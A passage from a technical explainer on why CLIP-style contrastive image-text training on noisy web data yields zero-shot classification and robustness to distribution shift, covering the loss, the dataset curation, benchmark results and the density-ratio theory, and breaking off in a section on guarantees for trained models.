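# Why contrastive training on noisy web image-text pairs generalises to new tasks, and what remains unexplained

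## How image-text contrastive training and zero-shot classification work

Contrastive image-text training is a machine-learning method that trains two neural networks, one for images and one for text, to give matching images and texts similar numerical representations. The training data consists of hundreds of millions of images from the web, each paired with the text that accompanied it. OpenAI's CLIP made the method widely known in 2021, and Google published a similar model, ALIGN, the same year. A trained model can sort images into categories that its developers never chose. The user types the category names, and the model picks the best-fitting name for each image without any labelled example images. These models also lose less accuracy than earlier image classifiers when the test images differ from the usual kind. Both results are surprising given how poor many of the web texts are,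 and they are not yet fully explained.

### Web images and their texts

Each training example is an image-text pair, meaning an image and the text found with it on a web page. The text is often the image's alt text, a short description included in the page for readers who cannot see the image, but it can also be a title or caption. Hardly anyone writes such text to train a model.

Some noisy web text still describes its image well. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced ALIGN, shows a few random pairs from its dataset of 1.8 billion. "Motorcycle front wheel" is as exact as a label, and "file london barge race 2 jpg" identifies the scene even though it is only a file name. Another text, which begins "thumbnail for version as of", has no bearing on its picture. It remained in the dataset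 even after a filter removed texts attached to more than ten images, such as "alt_img" and "1920x1080".

Many texts are true but nearly useless as descriptions of their images. The Flickr captions in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) include the descriptive "Kittens Morrissey and Marr relax on the bed" and the uninformative "Pedal Board 9 Back Camera". *BLIP* (2022), which proposes a way to clean such data, shows a picture with the web text "from bridge near my house", which records where the photographer stood. BLIP's own captioning network described the picture as birds flying over a lake at sunset. Other texts mix a useful phrase with padding. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found one in the public LAION-400M collection that names a dish, "St Louis Style Ribs", and then continues with sales talk.

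The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists mismatched pairs, in which the text does not describe the image, alongside boilerplate, spam and duplicates as ordinary contents of raw web data. Developers still use this material, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes web-scale collections of alt text and surrounding text as a defining trend in recent vision-language models.

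### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs. An image encoder turns each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector), and a text encoder turns each text into an embedding of the same length. The two encoders work separately, so an image and a text are compared only through their finished embeddings.

The program then divides each vector by its length, so that all have length one. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. This is the similarity score. Scoring every image against every text gives an N by N table. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other cells hold the negatives, which are the mismatched pairs that training should push apart.

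Here is an invented batch of three:

| | "motorcycle front wheel" | "kittens on the bed" | "view from the bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a motorcycle wheel | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Photo of two kittens | 0.00 | **0.30** | 0.10 |
| Photo of a motorcycle parked on a bridge | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.20** |

The contrastive loss turns this table into a set of multiple-choice questions. Each row asks which of the three texts belongs to this image, and each column asks which image belongs to this text. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, with the temperature τ written out, the loss is

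$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right)$$

where x_i is the embedding of image i and y_i the embedding of its text. The first fraction is the probability of the right text given the image, and the second is the probability of the right image given the text. Taking minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability is the usual cross-entropy loss of classification. Because the formula applies it in both directions, the loss is symmetric.

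Dividing the first row by τ = 0.1 gives 3.0, 1.0 and 1.5. Exponentiating gives 20.09, 2.72 and 4.48, so the correct text has a probability of 20.09 / 27.29 = 0.74 and the loss is 0.31. For the kittens, the probability is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. For the parked motorcycle, the probability is only 0.42 and the loss is 0.86, because "motorcycle front wheel" scores as high as the correct caption. The average loss over the rows is 0.45. The same calculation for the columns gives losses of 0.35, 0.24 and 0.68, with an average of 0.42. The loss for the whole batch is the mean of the two averages, about 0.43. Guessing at random among three options would give a loss of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3.

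The program then adjusts the weights of both encoders slightly to lower this number. This raises the diagonal similarities and lowers the others, with a stronger push on negatives that have wrongly received a higher probability. In the example, the strongest push therefore separates the parked motorcycle from the words "motorcycle front wheel", even though they partly fit the picture. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the loss assumes every other text in the batch is unrelated to the image, an assumption they call "usually noisy and imperfect".

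Training would hardly work without the temperature, τ. Cosines cannot exceed 1, so with τ = 1 the right text in the first row of the example would get a probability of just 0.37. CLIP's developers used batches of 32,768 pairs, where with τ = 1 the right text would get a probability of about 0.02% even if it scored 1 and all the others scored −1. Dividing by a small τ enlarges the differences between the cosines. CLIP learns τ during training along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, started it at 0.07 and capped the scaling so that training never multiplies the similarities by more than 100.

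Zhai and colleagues replace the multiple-choice questions with a yes-or-no question for each cell about whether its image and text belong together. Their sigmoid loss saves memory because it doesn't compare a cell with the rest of its row or column. The encoders, the table and the way people use the finished model stay the same.

### Turning class names into a classifier

Jia and colleagues point out that the image-to-text half of the loss is ordinary classification in which the paired texts act as very fine-grained labels. A conventional classifier stores a learned weight vector for each class. In contrastive training, the text encoder produces that vector from words, and the "classes" change with every batch. One can therefore apply the model to a new task by replacing the batch's captions with the names of that task's categories.

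This is zero-shot classification. For each class the user writes a prompt, typically "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on. The text encoder embeds each prompt once. The image encoder embeds the test image, and the answer is the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with it. To get probabilities, one applies the same softmax as in training, now over the C candidate classes:

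$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v(x), t(c))/\tau)}{\sum_{c'=1}^{C}\exp(\cos(v(x), t(c'))/\tau)}$$

Here v(x) is the image's embedding and t(c) is the embedding of the prompt for class c. This version of the procedure comes from *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026), but the procedure has barely changed since 2021. At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest CLIP allows, similarities of 0.29 for one class and 0.25 for another give odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of the first. The probabilities cover only the listed classes, so if these are "dog" and "cat", a picture of a teapot will be classified as one of the two.

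Prompts help partly because a bare class name can be ambiguous. As Radford and colleagues note, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. Prompts also help because a short sentence looks more like the text the encoder trained on than a single word does.

The main alternative to zero-shot classification is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the image encoder, runs the new task's labelled training images through it, and fits one linear layer that maps the embeddings to the classes. Both methods apply a linear classifier to the same image embeddings, but the probe learns its weights from the labelled images, while zero-shot classification gets them from the text encoder. A linear probe tests whether the image embeddings contain the information needed to separate the classes in a form that a linear classifier can use. Zero-shot classification also requires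 the text encoder to place each class name near the embeddings of matching images. If a model does well with a probe and badly with prompts, the problem is probably the prompt wording or the match between text and image embeddings, since both methods use the same image encoder.

Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" to describe performance on datasets the model did not train on. This is broader than the term's earlier meaning in computer vision, which was usually the recognition of kinds of object absent from training. Under the broader definition, the training data can include the concepts being tested. A CLIP model that recognises dogs zero-shot has almost certainly trained on many pictures whose texts mention dogs, but it has not trained on the new task's own labelled images or its list of classes.

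### ImageNet and its shifted versions

Most of the evidence comes from tests on ImageNet and related test sets. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, largely from Flickr, and its standard version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first choice is correct. Researchers have built several other test sets with different images of some or all of the same classes. A systematic difference between training and test images is called a distribution shift.

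ImageNetV2 has the mildest shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, using Flickr photos from a similar period and the same instructions to paid annotators, and obtained 10,000 new images. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. They could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images, which suggests that the new set is just slightly harder. The size of this difference is disputed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6% after correcting for statistical bias in how the set was assembled. I expect this bias to matter less when comparing two models on the same images.

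Two other sets change the visual style. ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, though some classes needed flipped and rotated copies to reach 50. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R from 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, including paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos. The original ImageNet annotators were told to collect only photos. ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

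ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe the set in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures, for example, and kept 80. They estimated human accuracy on the set at about 90%.

*ObjectNet* contains 50,000 pictures of everyday objects, which crowd workers took with mobile phones against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. *ObjectNet* reports that performance falls by 40–45% on these pictures. Some of the difficulty comes from the surroundings, since *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022) reports that the models improve by 20–30% when they receive the isolated object instead of the whole scene.

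### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness, because classifiers that do better on the original test set tend to do better on the shifted one too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted images but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

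Their solution is to ask how far a model exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They take a large group of standard ImageNet models, plot accuracy on the shifted set against accuracy on ImageNet, and fit a line, β. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted set. A model that behaves like the standard ones scores zero, however accurate it is.

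*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. Recht and colleagues fitted a line that can serve as a baseline, in which ImageNetV2 accuracy is 1.11 times ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2. A model with 76.2% on ImageNet should then get 64.4% on ImageNetV2. OpenAI's post *CLIP* compares two models with exactly that ImageNet score. ResNet-101, a conventional classifier, gets 64.3% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness, meaning its distance above the line, is roughly zero. CLIP gets 70.1%, which is 5.7 points above the line. Taori and colleagues fit their line after rescaling both axes, so their method would give a slightly different figure.

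The measure has limits. On ImageNet-A the line bends sharply, because models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance and stronger ones improve fast. The baseline models also all trained on ImageNet, so "shifted" means shifted away from ImageNet. A sketch, for example, is unfamiliar to a network trained only on photographs but may be quite familiar to one trained on web images.

An explanation has to cover both how a model can take on a new task named in words and how it can cope with unfamiliar images. A model can have the second ability without the first. Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. None of these networks has a text encoder, so none can accept a new class name. More data did not guarantee even this modest gain, since a network trained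 on 300 million of Google's images scored −0.23. Being able to accept class names does not by itself make a model robust, because the image encoder still has to place a pencil drawing of a dog near the prompt "a photo of a dog" in the shared space.

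## The 2021 CLIP experiment and the results that need explaining

Most of the results that researchers have since tried to explain come from OpenAI's original CLIP experiment. Its training data was less haphazard than the phrase "noisy web data" suggests, and its test results were very uneven.

### How OpenAI chose the 400 million pairs

Radford and colleagues built a new dataset because the existing ones were too small or had too little usable text. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, which paid annotators had labelled, had about 100,000 training photos each. YFCC100M had 100 million photos, but many of their titles were camera file names. Only 15 million photos remained once the team required a title or description in ordinary English.

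To build CLIP's training dataset, the researchers first drew up a list of 500,000 search queries. The list contained every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, word pairs that occur together unusually often, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and any remaining entries in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. They then searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of these queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. ImageNet's classes also come from WordNet, so the queries covered them.

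The cap of 20,000 matters because a few words dominate web text. OpenAI never released its dataset, and most replications use the public LAION collections (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*). By contrast, *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt OpenAI's procedure from its published description and applied it to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The paper found 5.6 billion matches between its query list and 1.6 billion texts. 16,000 queries, or 3.2% of the list, accounted for 94.5% of the matches, while 114,000 queries matched nothing. "Photo" alone matched 54 million times. The cap reduces the sample drawn for "photo" to about 20,000 pairs but keeps every pair that matches a rare query.

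Xu and colleagues then trained the same model on several datasets. Each run used 12.8 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats. The image encoder was a small Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model does with words.

| Training data | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random web pairs in all languages | 54.1% |
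| Random English pairs | 57.4% |
| English pairs that match a query | 60.8% |
| Matching pairs, with the cap | 65.5% |
| OpenAI's own dataset | 63.4% |

Training on random English pairs gives a score of 57.4%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Matching and capping together add 8.1 points, more than half of which come from the cap. OpenAI's selection therefore improved the model, but zero-shot classification doesn't depend on it. Xu and colleagues believe CLIP owes its success mainly to its data rather than to its architecture or training objective, but their experiments can't settle that because they kept both the architecture and the objective fixed.

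The selection used only the words in each text and did not check whether the text described its image. Radford and colleagues call the pairs "unfiltered and uncurated". *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) adds that balancing the words ignores the distribution of what the images show. For example, twenty thousand texts containing "beach" could all belong to similar pictures of sunsets.

### Predicting captions or matching them

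OpenAI first trained a model to predict an image's caption word by word, using a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformer used twice as much compute as the ResNet-50 image encoder it was paired with, but the system learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted a bag of words, meaning the words in the caption without their order. Radford and colleagues then kept the bag-of-words encoding but replaced prediction with contrastive matching, which made learning another four times faster, or twelve times faster than the first model.

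Their explanation is that the exact words beside a web image are very hard to predict because such texts vary so much. For the Flickr caption "Pedal Board 9 Back Camera", a captioning model is penalised for failing to predict "9 Back Camera", which nobody could guess from the photo. A contrastive model only has to rank this text above the others in the batch, and "pedal board" is probably enough for that.

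Contrastive training was more efficient than captioning in this set-up, but the comparison doesn't show that zero-shot classification requires contrastive training, because the captioning model was also learning the classes, only more slowly.

Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, repeated the comparison with nearly equal compute for captioning and contrastive models. They trained both on the same billion English image-text pairs, and each model saw up to nine billion pairs, counting repeats. The captioning models still did worse at zero-shot classification, but the gap shrank as the models grew. The gap was largest with a ResNet-50 image encoder, which OpenAI had used in its comparison, and much smaller with Vision Transformers.

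The difference almost disappeared when Tschannen and colleagues tested only the image embeddings, fitting linear probes with ten labelled images per ImageNet class. Among the smaller models, the best captioner reached 59.1% and the contrastive model 59.7%. Among the larger ones, the captioner was ahead, at 70.6% to 69.8%. For three quarters of its training examples, this captioner had to predict all the words at once. A normal captioner can often guess the later words of a sentence from the earlier ones, which gives the image encoder less to learn from. Without the all-at-once prediction, the smaller captioner reached 57.2%.

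They also froze the finished image encoders and trained a new text encoder to match each one. After 12 billion further pairs, the larger captioner's encoder reached 77.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.6% for the contrastive one. The experiment shows that captioning can produce a good image encoder, but the text encoder that made fast zero-shot classification possible was still trained contrastively. A captioner can also classify on its own by calculating how probable each class name is as a caption. It must repeat this calculation for every class and every image, whereas CLIP embeds the class names once.

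Captioning also did better than contrastive training on part of SugarCrepe, a test in which the model must prefer a correct caption to a slightly altered one. When the alteration swapped parts of the caption, a small captioner chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the matched contrastive model and 50% for guessing.

Later work has revived the bag-of-words approach too. In *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024) use the word pieces in each caption directly as class labels. Their method needs no text encoder or large batches, and they report encouraging scaling compared with CLIP. *SuperCLIP* (2025) adds a similar classification loss to the contrastive one, which recovers information in the texts that contrastive training often misses and improves zero-shot classification, retrieval and linear probes. So the contrastive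 loss can't fully explain why web text produces good image encoders. Its clearest advantages are faster learning and a text encoder that can turn any class name into a classifier.

### Where CLIP succeeded

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained on ImageNet's labelled images. The previous zero-shot result, from Visual N-Grams in 2017, was 11.5%. Radford and colleagues warn that comparing the two zero-shot systems is unfair, since CLIP used ten times as much data and probably over 1,000 times the training compute. But when they trained a CLIP model on the Visual N-Grams dataset, it matched the older system's score within a day on one graphics processor.

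Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets. On 27 of them, they compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe that used ResNet-50 embeddings and all of each dataset's labelled training images. CLIP was more accurate on 16. It was more than 20 points ahead on car models and on dishes of food, and 14.5 points ahead on Kinetics700, a test of human actions in video. It was more than 10 points behind on flower species and aircraft variants. They suspect that such differences mostly reflect how much CLIP's and ResNet-50's training sets contain about each subject.

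Comparing zero-shot classification with linear probes on CLIP's own embeddings shows how useful the prompts are when the image encoder is held fixed. Averaged over 20 datasets, zero-shot classification used no labelled images but was as accurate as a linear probe trained on four per class. A prompt can help because it states the class directly, while a single photo of a dog on a sofa leaves open whether the class is the dog, the breed or the sofa. The number of labelled images a probe needed to match the prompts varied widely, from 16 per class on ImageNet to an estimated 184 on another dataset. On flower species and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, a probe trained on one image per class beat the prompts.

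When trained on all the labelled data, the probe usually beat zero-shot classification by 10 to 25 points, and the two methods came within three points of each other on only five datasets. The image embeddings thus contained much more usable information than zero-shot classification extracted.

Zero-shot CLIP also reduced the gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on seven shifted test sets by up to 75%. Fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet's labels raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Radford and colleagues could not confidently explain this.

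Copies of test images in the training data explain very little of CLIP's success. A search for near-duplicates in 35 test sets found a median overlap of 2.2%, and the largest estimated boost to any overall score was 0.6 points. Country211, a test of recognising where a photo was taken, had an overlap of 21.5% but gained only 0.2 points, perhaps because the texts with those photos often didn't mention the place. The search didn't measure the effect of training images that resemble the test images in style or subject without being copies.

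More seriously, the tests were not fully blind. The developers repeatedly checked scores on validation sets with thousands of labelled examples while building CLIP, and they wrote special prompts for some datasets, such as "a satellite photo of a {label}". On ImageNet, using a prompt template and averaging over 80 prompts raised accuracy by almost five points compared with using bare class names. A user with a new task and no labelled data would not have this advantage, but the advantage is far too small to account for CLIP's 76.2% accuracy.

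### Where it failed

Zero-shot CLIP did poorly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph node tissue, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, and recognising German traffic signs. Its accuracy could be close to chance when judging the distance to the nearest car in a photo. Radford and colleagues point out that untrained people can count objects and recognise traffic signs. They are less sure that tumour detection is a fair zero-shot test, since most people couldn't do it without instruction either.

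These failures probably have different causes. On traffic signs, a linear probe on CLIP's embeddings beat one on the best ImageNet model's embeddings by 14.7 points. CLIP's image encoder therefore distinguishes the signs, and much of the problem must lie in the prompts or the text encoder. The same goes for EuroSAT, where one labelled example per class was enough to beat the prompts. For counting and tumour detection, accuracy was still low with a probe, so the weakness seems to lie in the image embeddings and better-worded prompts are unlikely to fix it.

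Zero-shot CLIP did poorly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It classified 88% correctly, which is worse than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels. Yet it was good at reading digitally rendered text, which is common on the web. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation, and instead relies on a training set so varied that most test images resemble something in it.

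In a small experiment, five volunteers sorted photos of pets into 37 breeds and averaged 54% accuracy without seeing any examples. One example photo per breed raised this to 76%. CLIP scored 93.5% using text prompts and no examples, but it had no comparable way to combine its knowledge of breeds with a new example. A probe fitted to one example per class typically does worse than the prompts, because it ignores what the text encoder has learned.

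### Zero-shot accuracy since 2021

Accuracy on ImageNet has risen considerably. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, report these zero-shot scores for their own models and earlier ones:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large (2021) | 75.5% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| MetaCLIP, large (2023) | 79.2% | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| SigLIP 2, large (2025) | 82.5% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
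| SigLIP 2, largest (2025) | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% |

Xu and colleagues trained MetaCLIP on their reconstructed data, and the version shown here used 2.5 billion pairs. The ObjectNet test uses fewer classes than ImageNet, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. For comparison, the best ImageNet classifier when CLIP was released, which had been trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 88.4%.

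SigLIP 2 adds other losses to the contrastive sigmoid loss used in the original SigLIP. It uses a captioning loss from the start of training and two image-only losses for the last fifth. Its training dataset contains 10 billion images. Its scores show what the model family can now do, but not how much of the gain comes from the contrastive loss.

The choice of language still makes a large difference. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on image-text pairs from the worldwide web, using query lists for more than 300 languages. The model reached 81.3% on ImageNet but only 50.2%, then a record, on Babel-ImageNet, which gives the class names in other languages. Adding the other languages also improved its ImageNet accuracy in English, which had been 80.5%. But this model was larger than any CLIP model OpenAI had trained, and in a model the size of OpenAI's largest, adding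 them lowered English accuracy.

A model could also gain ten points on ImageNet without improving on CLIP's other weak points, such as detecting tumours, estimating distances and counting objects. The zero-shot comparisons for SigLIP 2 don't test these tasks, since they cover only everyday objects and the retrieval of matching images and captions.

### Questions the results raise

The loss only trains the model to match particular images with particular texts. Why does this produce embeddings that let a short prompt work as a classifier for thousands of images it was never paired with in training?

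CLIP's failure on handwritten digits suggests that it succeeds where its training data covers the test. If so, accuracy should fall when researchers remove training images that resemble the test set, and rise with the number of training pairs that mention a concept. It is unclear, however, what counts as coverage. To recognise a sketch of a dog, the model may need to have trained on sketches of dogs, or photos of dogs and sketches of other things may be enough. It is also unclear whether captions make the model more robust than ordinary class labels on the same images would.

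## What the contrastive loss learns in theory

Mathematics partly explains why zero-shot classification works. With unlimited data and encoders flexible enough to give any score to any image-text pair, the similarity score that minimises the contrastive loss measures how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance. Under certain conditions, choosing the label whose text scores highest is also the best possible way to classify an image. Real models only approximate this ideal, and it is much harder to establish how closely.

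### The best possible score

Let s(x, y) be the model's score for image x and text y, which is the cosine similarity of their embeddings divided by the temperature. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a random training pair consists of x and y, and let p(x) and p(y) be the overall probabilities of x and y.

Take an image x and a batch of N texts, one of which belongs to it. If the true partner is y_j, then y_j comes from the texts that accompany x, with probability p(y_j | x), while the other texts come from the general pool. The probability of getting this set of texts is

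$$p(y_j\mid x)\prod_{k\neq j}p(y_k)=\frac{p(y_j\mid x)}{p(y_j)}\prod_{k=1}^{N}p(y_k)$$

The product on the right is the same whichever text is the partner, so it cancels when we compare the candidates. Each text is equally likely to be the partner beforehand, and Bayes' rule therefore gives

$$P(y_j \text{ is the partner})=\frac{r(x,y_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} r(x,y_k)},\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

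The quantity r is the density ratio. A ratio of 2 means the image and text occur together twice as often as they would if web pages paired images and texts at random.

The cross-entropy loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The model's probability for y_j has the same form as the true probability, with e^{s(x, y_j)} in place of r(x, y_j). The two are equal for every possible batch only if e^{s(x, y)} is proportional to r(x, y) for the given image. Then s(x, y) = log r(x, y) + a(x), where a(x) can be any number that depends only on the image, because adding the same number to a whole row of scores doesn't change its softmax.

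That covers the half of the loss that matches images to texts. By the same argument, the other half requires s(x, y) = log r(x, y) + b(y), where b depends only on the text. Both equations can hold only if a(x) = b(y) for every image and text, which makes both of them equal to a single constant c:

$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+c$$

Lin and Mei (2025) prove in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* that the log density ratio minimises the expected loss at any batch size, so the argument doesn't require large batches. Their proof concerns SimCLR, which trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image, but SimCLR's loss has the same symmetric form as CLIP's.

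Here is an invented web with two types of image and three captions. The table shows the probability of each pair:

| | "dog" | "cat" | "sale" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog images | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Cat images | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If images and captions combined at random, a dog image would have the caption "dog" with probability 0.40 × 0.33 = 0.132. The actual probability is 0.30, so the ratio is 2.27. The same calculation for each cell gives:

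| Density ratio | "dog" | "cat" | "sale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog images | 2.27 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Cat images | 0.15 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

"Sale" has a ratio of exactly 1 with both types of image, and its logarithm is 0, so the caption doesn't indicate which animal is in the picture. A dog image is four times as likely to have the caption "sale" as the caption "cat", but dividing by each caption's overall frequency removes that advantage. Uninformative captions therefore need not mislead an ideal model, although they do waste training examples. A few wrong captions don't reverse the order either, since "dog" still fits dog images far better than cat images even when some cat images have that caption. Captions assigned completely at random would pull all the ratios towards 1.

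In a batch containing each caption once, the ideal model gives a dog image probabilities of 0.67 (2.27 / 3.38) for "dog", 0.03 for "cat" and 0.30 for "sale". It can't do better, because some dog images have the caption "sale".

In very large batches, the lowest possible loss is log N minus the mutual information between images and texts. The mutual information is the average of log r over the true pairs, which is 0.36 in the example. With 32,768 pairs per batch, guessing would give a loss of 10.40, and a perfect model would still have a loss of about 10.04 because thousands of images in the batch would share each caption.

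### When the highest-scoring prompt is the best answer

The most accurate classifier anyone could build from the image alone picks the class c with the highest probability p(c | x). To connect this with the density ratio, suppose that the caption carries everything the image reveals about the class. We can then go from image to caption and from caption to class:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_y p(c\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)$$

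By the definition of the ratio, p(y | x) = p(y) r(x, y). By Bayes' rule, p(c | y) p(y) = p(c) p(y | c). Substituting both gives

$$p(c\mid x)=p(c)\sum_y p(y\mid c)\,r(x,y)$$

The sum is the average density ratio between the image and the captions that images of class c tend to have. The best classifier multiplies this average by the frequency of the class. Zero-shot classification leaves out the class frequency and uses one or a few prompts instead of the whole range of captions. It therefore gives the best possible answer if the classes are equally frequent, the prompts represent the captions equally well for every class, and the captions contain the information the image gives about the class.

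Unequal class frequencies are the easiest problem to fix. Suppose 95% of a wildlife camera's photos show deer and 5% show dogs, and a blurry photo has a ratio of 3 with the dog prompt and 1 with the deer prompt. Zero-shot classification labels it a dog. But multiplying each ratio by the class frequency gives 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 for dog and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 for deer, so the probability that the animal is a deer is about 86%. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes CLIP's zero-shot classifier as a logistic regression without a bias term, which would normally account for class frequencies. A user who knows the frequencies can add log p(c) to each class's score. This correction has no effect on a test set with the same number of images per class, such as ImageNet-Sketch.

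The other two conditions are harder to meet. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, turn them into an error bound. They compare the best direct prediction from the image, η\*, with the prediction that goes through text, η_ρ, where ρ describes how the user chooses prompts:

$$\|\eta_\rho-\eta_*\|^2\;\lesssim\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[I(X;Y\mid Z)\right]}_{\text{residual dependence}}+\underbrace{\|g_\rho-g_P\|^2}_{\text{prompt bias}}$$

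Here X is the image, Y is the label, Z is the caption, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The result assumes that an image would be captioned the same way in the test data as in the training data.

Prompt bias measures how far the user's prompts misrepresent the link between captions and classes. For a given class, g_P(z) is the probability that an image with caption z belongs to it, and g_ρ(z) is the probability implied by the user's prompts. If a task includes both dogs and athletes and the user writes "boxer" as the prompt for the dog class, g_ρ("boxer") is 1 for that class. If only half of the images captioned "boxer" show dogs, g_P("boxer") is 0.5. The formula weights the squared difference, 0.25, by how common the caption is.

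Mehta and Harchaoui used ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photos from Flickr with their original captions, to measure how much accuracy ordinary prompts lose. They drew three sets of 50 classes and compared 18 standard templates with real captions of other images from the same class. About ten real captions per class were enough to beat the templates, and accuracy kept rising until about a hundred. The gain reached almost 15 points for a ResNet-50 trained on 15 million pairs from YFCC, which also come from Flickr. This may explain part of the gain, because the real captions resembled the model's training text. The method needs captions already sorted by class, so it is useful for measuring the loss from templates but not as a practical zero-shot method.

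A user without such captions can ask a language model to write varied descriptions of each class. When Mehta and Harchaoui did this with Llama 3, top-five accuracy on a texture test rose by nearly 20 points for two of their models. But on flower species, the single template "a photo of a ____, a type of flower" often did better than the generated prompts. More prompts help only if they resemble the captions people write for such pictures.

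Residual dependence is the information about the label that remains in the image once the caption is known. Suppose the task is to tell whether a dog faces left or right, and captions never depend on this. Every text has the same density ratio with left-facing dogs as with otherwise identical right-facing dogs, so no prompt can separate them. This could help explain why CLIP did so badly at judging the distance to the nearest car, which people rarely mention in captions. More detailed captions would reduce the problem in principle. A linear probe might still succeed because the encoder may happen to preserve the information, although doing so does not lower the ideal loss.

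Mehta and Harchaoui varied the residual dependence in a simulation and found that CLIP's accuracy approached that of the best direct classifier as this dependence fell towards zero.

The condition is stricter than accuracy requires, because a classifier can get every answer right even when its probabilities are badly wrong. In the dog-and-cat example, the caption "sale" doesn't determine the class, although the image does, so inferring the class through the captions gives a dog image only a 76% probability of belonging to the class "dog". The true probability is 100%, but the classifier still answers correctly because 76% is more than half.

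### Guarantees for trained models

A real model's loss is never exactly at its minimum. In *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) derive a guarantee for models whose loss comes close. They assume that the image and text in each pair share a feature, such as the set of objects that both involve, which takes one of K values. They also assume that, given this feature, the rest of the image is independent of the rest of the text. The zero-shot task is to identify the feature's value using one prompt for each possible value.

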